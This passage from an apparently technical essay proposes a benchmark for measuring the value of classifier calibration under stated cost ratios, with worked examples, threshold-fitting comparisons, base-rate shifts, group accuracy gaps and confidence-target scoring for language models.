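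A company often needs only a rough range of costs to choose a classifier. Casati and colleagues plot value against k, much as doctors plot net benefit against t. If one classifier's curve is higher over the whole plausible range of k, the company can choose that classifier. In the electronics table, a company that puts k between 4 and 10 should choose logistic regression, with or without recalibration.

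The curves cross between k = 1 and k = 10, so if k could be anywhere in that range, the choice depends on the costs. Among the recalibrated models at the five tested values of k, wrongly choosing logistic regression loses at most 0.092 per review, at k = 1, and wrongly choosing tri-training loses at most 0.098, at k = 10. An average over the range would be less informative because it depends on how likely each k is. Casati and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the area under the curve separately for low and high values of k.

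The range of thresholds needs a reason. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses thresholds from 10% to 40%, on the grounds that very few men would choose a biopsy at a risk below 10%. The 2023 paper treats 5% to 25% as reasonable for aggressive cancer. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, which are above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation but below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. That study recalibrated its model before computing net benefit, so its result applies to the recalibrated model.

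Underestimating k can lose more per case than overestimating it. Consider a company with calibrated confidences that is unsure whether k is 4, which gives a threshold of 0.80, or 9, which gives 0.90. If k is really 4 and the company uses 0.90, it refers cases that would each have earned up to 0.5 on average. If k is really 9 and it uses 0.80, it accepts cases that each lose up to 1 on average. Unless one value of k is much more likely than the other, the higher threshold is the safer choice.

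A single k cannot describe every process. Casati and colleagues point out that the harm from errors may grow faster than their number, for example when customers lose trust in a support service that often misunderstands their requests. A low-confidence answer can also be useful as a suggestion for an employee to confirm. In that case, giving a referral a value of zero understates what the classifier contributes.

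## A benchmark design that would show the value of calibration

Miscalibration costs a user money only when it leads the software to accept or refer the wrong cases. To measure that cost, a tester needs to set the threshold without using the correct answers and compare two systems that differ in calibration but not in accuracy or ranking. Few published tests meet both conditions.

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested Jev on 1,373 medical examination questions. Jev assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to 52.9% of its answers, and 93.4% of those were right. Its probabilities were also the best calibrated in the comparison. But GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, was just as accurate when it accepted a similar share of the questions. A comparison at equal coverage doesn't depend on calibration, so this result doesn't show how much Jev's better calibration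 is worth. Applying the 0.9 threshold to both models' probabilities and comparing the gains would give a rough estimate.

### How existing tests set their thresholds

| Test | Who or what set the threshold | Labels used to set it | Number of thresholds | Costs stated | Ranking held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan example (ICLR Blogposts) | The bank's costs, or the reader | None, or loan outcomes | Any cutoff | Yes | Yes |
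| Images (Traub and colleagues) | No single threshold | None | All | No | No |
| Documents (Jothi) | Two accuracy targets; also a fixed 0.8 | The test answers; none for 0.8 | Three | No | No |
| 37 datasets (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*) | Fixed, then fitted for F1 | None, then 1,000 per dataset | Two per question | No | Yes, fixed against fitted |
| Generated questions (*TypedBench*) | Stated costs | None | One cost table per task | Yes | No |
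| Prompt injection (techtrenches.dev) | The engineer | None | One | No | No |
| Code checks (Rathnasuriya and Yang) | No single threshold | None | All | No | Nearly, before and after recalibration |
| AI failures (*Just Ask Jev*) | Fixed, then fitted for F1 | None, ten, or half the cases | Up to three per benchmark | No | Yes, fixed against fitted |
| Medical questions (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho) | Fixed at 0.9 | None | One | No | No |
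| Product reviews (Sayin and colleagues) | Stated costs | None | Five | Yes | Yes, before and after recalibration |
| Invoices (Kivimäki and colleagues) | Required accuracy | Labelled invoices | One | No | No |

Sayin and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of calibration, because on product reviews they scored each model at cost-based thresholds before and after recalibration that preserved the ranking of its confidences. But they did not include scores for fitted thresholds, so a company with labels cannot tell from their results whether it needs calibrated confidences.

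A benchmark can also avoid thresholds and report expected calibration error (ECE). *General Decision Models* (2026) scores decision models on 36 datasets by accuracy, ECE and Brier penalty. Intern-Decision-4B has a lower ECE than SII-Decision-4B, 0.015 against 0.084, but SII-Decision-4B is slightly more accurate and has the lower Brier penalty, 0.383 against 0.399. A company choosing between them for automation would still need to know how each performs at the company's own threshold.

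The design below combines the useful parts of these tests. It is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

### A copy with the same ranking

The central control is a copy of the system that makes the same decisions in the same order but reports distorted confidences. Take System A from the image example, which gives 500 decisions a confidence of 0.96 and another 500 a confidence of 0.64, and is perfectly calibrated. Raising each confidence to the power 0.187 gives an overconfident copy with confidences of 0.99 and 0.92. Squaring each confidence gives an underconfident copy with 0.92 and 0.41. The table shows what each version earns with the threshold at k/(1 + k):

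| k | Threshold | System A | Overconfident copy | Underconfident copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 600 | 600 | 460 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 300 | −1,000 | 300 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0 | −120 | 0 |

Since all three versions have the same accuracy and ranking, any difference within a row comes from calibration. Overconfidence would appear harmless in a benchmark run only at k = 1, even though it lowers the score by 1,300 points per 1,000 decisions at k = 9.

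The loss appears only at some values of k because it depends on where the threshold falls. Accepting the worse half of the decisions is worthwhile only when k is below about 1.8, but the overconfident copy keeps accepting them until k reaches 11.5. Between 11.5 and 24 it makes the same choices as System A, and above 24 it wrongly accepts the better half. Underconfidence can lose a user only the gains that the software passes up, while the loss from overconfidence has no such limit because the penalty for each accepted error grows with k.

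The benchmark should also compare the gain predicted from the confidences with the actual gain. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues found in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* that probabilities which match outcomes on average can still wrongly forecast the loss from a particular decision rule. At k = 1, the overconfident copy earns the same 600 as System A, but the gain predicted from its confidences is 910. A company that used this forecast to decide whether automation would cover its running costs could decide wrongly, even though the software had accepted the right cases. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a related diagnostic, Cutoff Calibration Error, which checks calibration over whole intervals of stated probability.

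The tester should rescale the single confidence attached to each decision rather than change the model's temperature, because a new temperature can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two options. For a yes/no question, the tester should fix the answer first and then rescale the confidence in it, because rescaling the probability of "yes" can also change the ranking.

The size of the distortion needs justification, because a severe enough distortion would make any system's calibration look valuable. One option is to copy the error of a real competitor. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Gemma-4-E4B had an average confidence of 0.936 on Choice questions but was right 72.8% of the time, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The overconfident copy of System A has a gap of 15.5 points, which is well within what users encounter.

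To test a commercial product, the tester would benchmark the product as sold, a copy made as overconfident as a named competitor, and a copy recalibrated on separate labels with a curve that preserves the order of the confidence scores. The amount by which the product outperforms the overconfident copy is the value of the calibration the customer is paying for, and the amount by which it trails the recalibrated copy is what better calibration could still add.

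### Three ways to set the threshold

Each version of each system then gets three kinds of score at every cost ratio:

1. The tester computes the threshold from the costs, using no labels.
2. The tester fits the threshold on 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled decisions, choosing the one with the highest gain in that sample, and repeats this with many random samples.
3. The tester finds the best threshold in hindsight, using the test answers. No user could do this, so it serves only as an upper limit.

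The next table gives these scores for System A and its overconfident copy. It assumes that each labelled sample is split evenly between the two confidence levels and that ties between thresholds go to the higher one. The fitted and hindsight scores are the same for both versions, as follows from the proof for rescaled confidences.

| k | System A, from costs | Overconfident copy, from costs | Either, 10 labels | Either, 100 labels | Either, 1,000 labels | Either, in hindsight |
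|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 565 | 596 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 291 | 398 | 400 | 400 |
| 9 | 300 | −1,000 | 131 | 285 | 300 | 300 |

Ten labels are too few because one error can change the outcome. At k = 9, the user correctly accepts only the better half in 73% of samples. In 18% of samples, at least one of the five better decisions is wrong, so the user accepts nothing. In the remaining 9%, all ten are right, so the user accepts everything and loses 1,000.

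The hindsight score minus the score from costs is the number of points the user loses to miscalibration. At k = 9, this is zero for System A and 1,300 for its overconfident copy. The score from costs minus the fitted score is the advantage of trusting the stated confidences over fitting a threshold. At k = 9, that advantage for System A is 169 points when the threshold is fitted on ten labels, 15 on a hundred, and zero on a thousand. For the overconfident copy, it is −1,131 even with ten labels, so its user should fit the threshold.

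Results for Jev are mixed. In *Just Ask Jev*, fitting a threshold on ten labels raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, but it lowered F1 by 0.025 on benchmarks with validated labels.

Even the hindsight score is usually far below what a perfect selector would earn. At k = 4, a selector that accepted exactly the 800 correct decisions would earn 800, twice as much as System A. For yes/no decisions, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* similarly separates the loss due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, from the loss that remains because cases with the same score can have different true probabilities. A vendor needs to know which loss is larger before deciding whether to recalibrate the model or train it further.

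*Beyond Ranking* (2026), a study of search results, comes close to this three-way comparison. It tested how well Jev and other models judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and found none of them calibrated against human assessors. After recalibrating Jev, the researchers used its probabilities to choose how many passages to return for each query. This gave an F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a threshold tuned on labelled queries and 0.506 for always returning ten passages.

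Most of the computed cut-off's lead over the fixed list of ten may come from adapting the list's length to the query, which the tuned threshold also does. The computed cut-off also needs human labels, because recalibration depends on them. Applying the same rule to Jev's probabilities before and after recalibration would isolate the effect of calibration.

### Cost ratios, tasks and base rates

The benchmark should publish its penalty ratios before anyone runs a model. Ratios of 1, 4, 9, 19 and 99 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which cover both minor and serious errors. The benchmark should report results separately for each ratio, because the largest penalties would dominate an average.

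Each task also needs its own result, because a company that automates one task will face the calibration error on that task rather than the error pooled over many tasks. *Just Ask Jev* measured an ECE of 0.047 for Jev when it pooled all its benchmarks, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Perfect calibration would have given a median of about 0.074 because of sampling noise. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and pooling cancelled many of these errors.

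The benchmark should then change how common each class is. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half of the messages are attacks, and it gives a message a 0.90 probability of being an attack. If attacks make up only 5% of real traffic, but the messages within each class are otherwise the same, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19. The true probability is then 0.32, though the detector still outputs 0.90. Software that blocks such messages at k = 9 loses an average of 5.8 points per message.

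The tester can simulate the new base rate without new labels by giving each attack a nineteenth of the weight of a harmless message. One score should use the original probabilities, and another should correct them using the new base rate, since some users will know it. Estimating the new rate from the model's own scores is less reliable. *Just Ask Jev* reports that F1 fell to between 0.571 and 0.690 with a standard method for doing this.

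### Ties, margins of error and baselines

The rules should specify in advance how to treat decisions with equal confidence. A simple rule is to accept every decision at or above the threshold, so that tied decisions are accepted or referred together. Accepting or referring decisions at the break-even point makes no difference if the probabilities are true. But if a model reports 0.80 for many decisions that are right 70% of the time, the tie rule affects the result at k = 4, where the threshold is 0.80.

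Ties also matter when fitting thresholds. With ten labels and k = 4, System A earns 291 on average if the higher of two equally good thresholds is chosen, but only 233 if the lower one is. The copies also need unrounded confidences, because rounding an overconfident copy's confidences to steps of 0.01, like Jev's, would create ties among many of the highest values.

Tang and Zheng report that, in one study, 4 of 510 labels changed when Jev received the same requests a second time. The tester should therefore store one set of answers and compute every copy and every score from it. Separate runs could show how much the results vary.

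Each gap needs a confidence interval. At k = 4, System A leads its overconfident copy by 400 points per 1,000 decisions. With 1,000 independent test decisions, the 95% interval runs from about 292 to 508, and narrowing it to ±50 points would take about 4,700 decisions. When several questions come from the same document or template, the tester should resample them as a group, as *Just Ask Jev* does, because related questions carry less information than independent ones.

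Comparing the results with two simple policies, accepting every case and referring cases at random, shows whether the confidences are useful at all. Accepting every case earns System A's user 600, 0 and −1,000 at k = 1, 4 and 9, the same as with the overconfident copy. Random referral scales these totals in proportion to coverage. At k = 4 and 50% coverage, it earns zero on average, while using System A's confidences to choose which cases to refer earns 400.

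### Announced confidence targets

Part of this design already exists for language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposed that each test question state a confidence target t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the cost rule with k = t/(1 − t), except that the model itself decides whether to answer.

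"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and one gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Some school and university entrance exams have long subtracted points for mistakes and told candidates so.

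Stating the target lets one model adapt to every penalty. Without it, a cautious model can do best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adapt "behavioral calibration" and suggest checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. They recommend adding targets to established benchmarks instead of creating separate hallucination tests.

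"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as examples, but it lists a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer at the 0.75 threshold, where its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. If a benchmark used the listed penalty, models instructed to abstain below 0.75 confidence would score better on average by answering whenever their confidence was above about 0.67.

In later tests, models largely ignored the stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty on very hard expert questions, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics problems. The models answered almost all the questions even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them. Models released since then may do better.

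*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) identifies one reason why an earlier attempt to train this behaviour failed. The training method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers earn 1 and half lose 9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the training signals are +1 and −1. The signals are the same if wrong answers lose only 1. The division removes the size of the penalty, which encodes the confidence target.

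He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. They then tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target. If those averages came from a single set of questions, the model would lose about 0.46 points per question at a target of 0.9, so a user would do better to refer every question.

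Three-way scoring can be adapted to such models, although they report no confidence to rescale. The tester can score the model after telling it each of three targets: the one that follows from the costs, the one that is most profitable on 10, 100 or 1,000 labels, and the one that proves best in hindsight. A user who needs a threshold of 0.80 might find, for example, that the model works best when told 0.90.

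The model may also give different answers at different targets, which would mix the effects of accuracy and abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates these effects by comparing methods at equal coverage. It counts wrong answers that became right, right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that the model withheld. A test of calibration should keep the answers the same if possible, and otherwise report this breakdown.

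### Accuracy gaps between groups

A positive total gain can hide harm to some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selection by confidence on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, in each of which models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. On the X-rays, for example, a model may learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the tube used to treat it, and then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have fluid but no tube.

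Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited less. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, halving the coverage raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the weakest group's accuracy fell as coverage fell, because the model was most confident about its errors in that group.

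Jones and colleagues compared these results with a hypothetical selector that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them at random across groups. Suppose the software accepts 60% of correct decisions and 20% of wrong ones. For a group with 65% initial accuracy, the hypothetical selector's accuracy on accepted decisions would be 0.65 × 0.6 / (0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2), or 85%. Selecting by confidence did substantially worse than this selector for the groups with the lowest initial accuracy. Selection improved accuracy in every group when the models had been trained to have similar accuracy across groups at full coverage.

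The benchmark should therefore report coverage, selective accuracy and gain for each group, next to this reference. At equal coverage, a rescaled copy accepts the same people as the original, so correcting its confidences with one curve for everyone cannot narrow a gap between groups. A separate curve for each group could narrow it, because separate curves change how cases from different groups rank against each other. But the company would need to know each person's group and have enough labeled cases from every group.

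### Gaming and the cost of labels

A vendor could exploit a score based only on the gap between the hindsight threshold and the cost threshold, because a classifier that always reports the same confidence, like the spam filter that returns 0.6 for every email, would have no gap. The main ranking should therefore use the gain from cost thresholds, and the gaps should be published to explain it.

With a single published cost ratio, a vendor could also report 1.00 for every decision just above the threshold and 0 for every decision below it. This would produce the same gain as calibrated confidences, but the numbers would be useless at other ratios. Using several ratios makes this harder, and the organisers could make it harder still by publishing a range in advance and drawing extra ratios from it after storing every model's answers.

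If the tasks are public, a vendor can calibrate a model on the test questions. The main results should therefore come from tasks that vendors have not seen, and no labels should be released until scoring is complete.

The design needs 40,000 labels, because each of the 20 tasks uses 1,000 for fitting and another 1,000 for testing. At half a minute per label, labeling would take about 333 hours, and difficult medical or legal cases would take far longer. However, the same labels can be used for every system, copy, cost ratio and base rate, and the samples of 10 and 100 can come from the 1,000 set aside for fitting.

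A tester who only wants to compare a system with its copy can label even fewer decisions, because those that both versions accept or both refer don't affect the difference. At k = 4, only the 500 decisions with a confidence of 0.64 in System A need labels, and at k = 1 none do. Generated questions with computed answers, like those in *TypedBench*, are even cheaper and could expose large failures early. The organisers could then spend their labelling budget on text from real customers.
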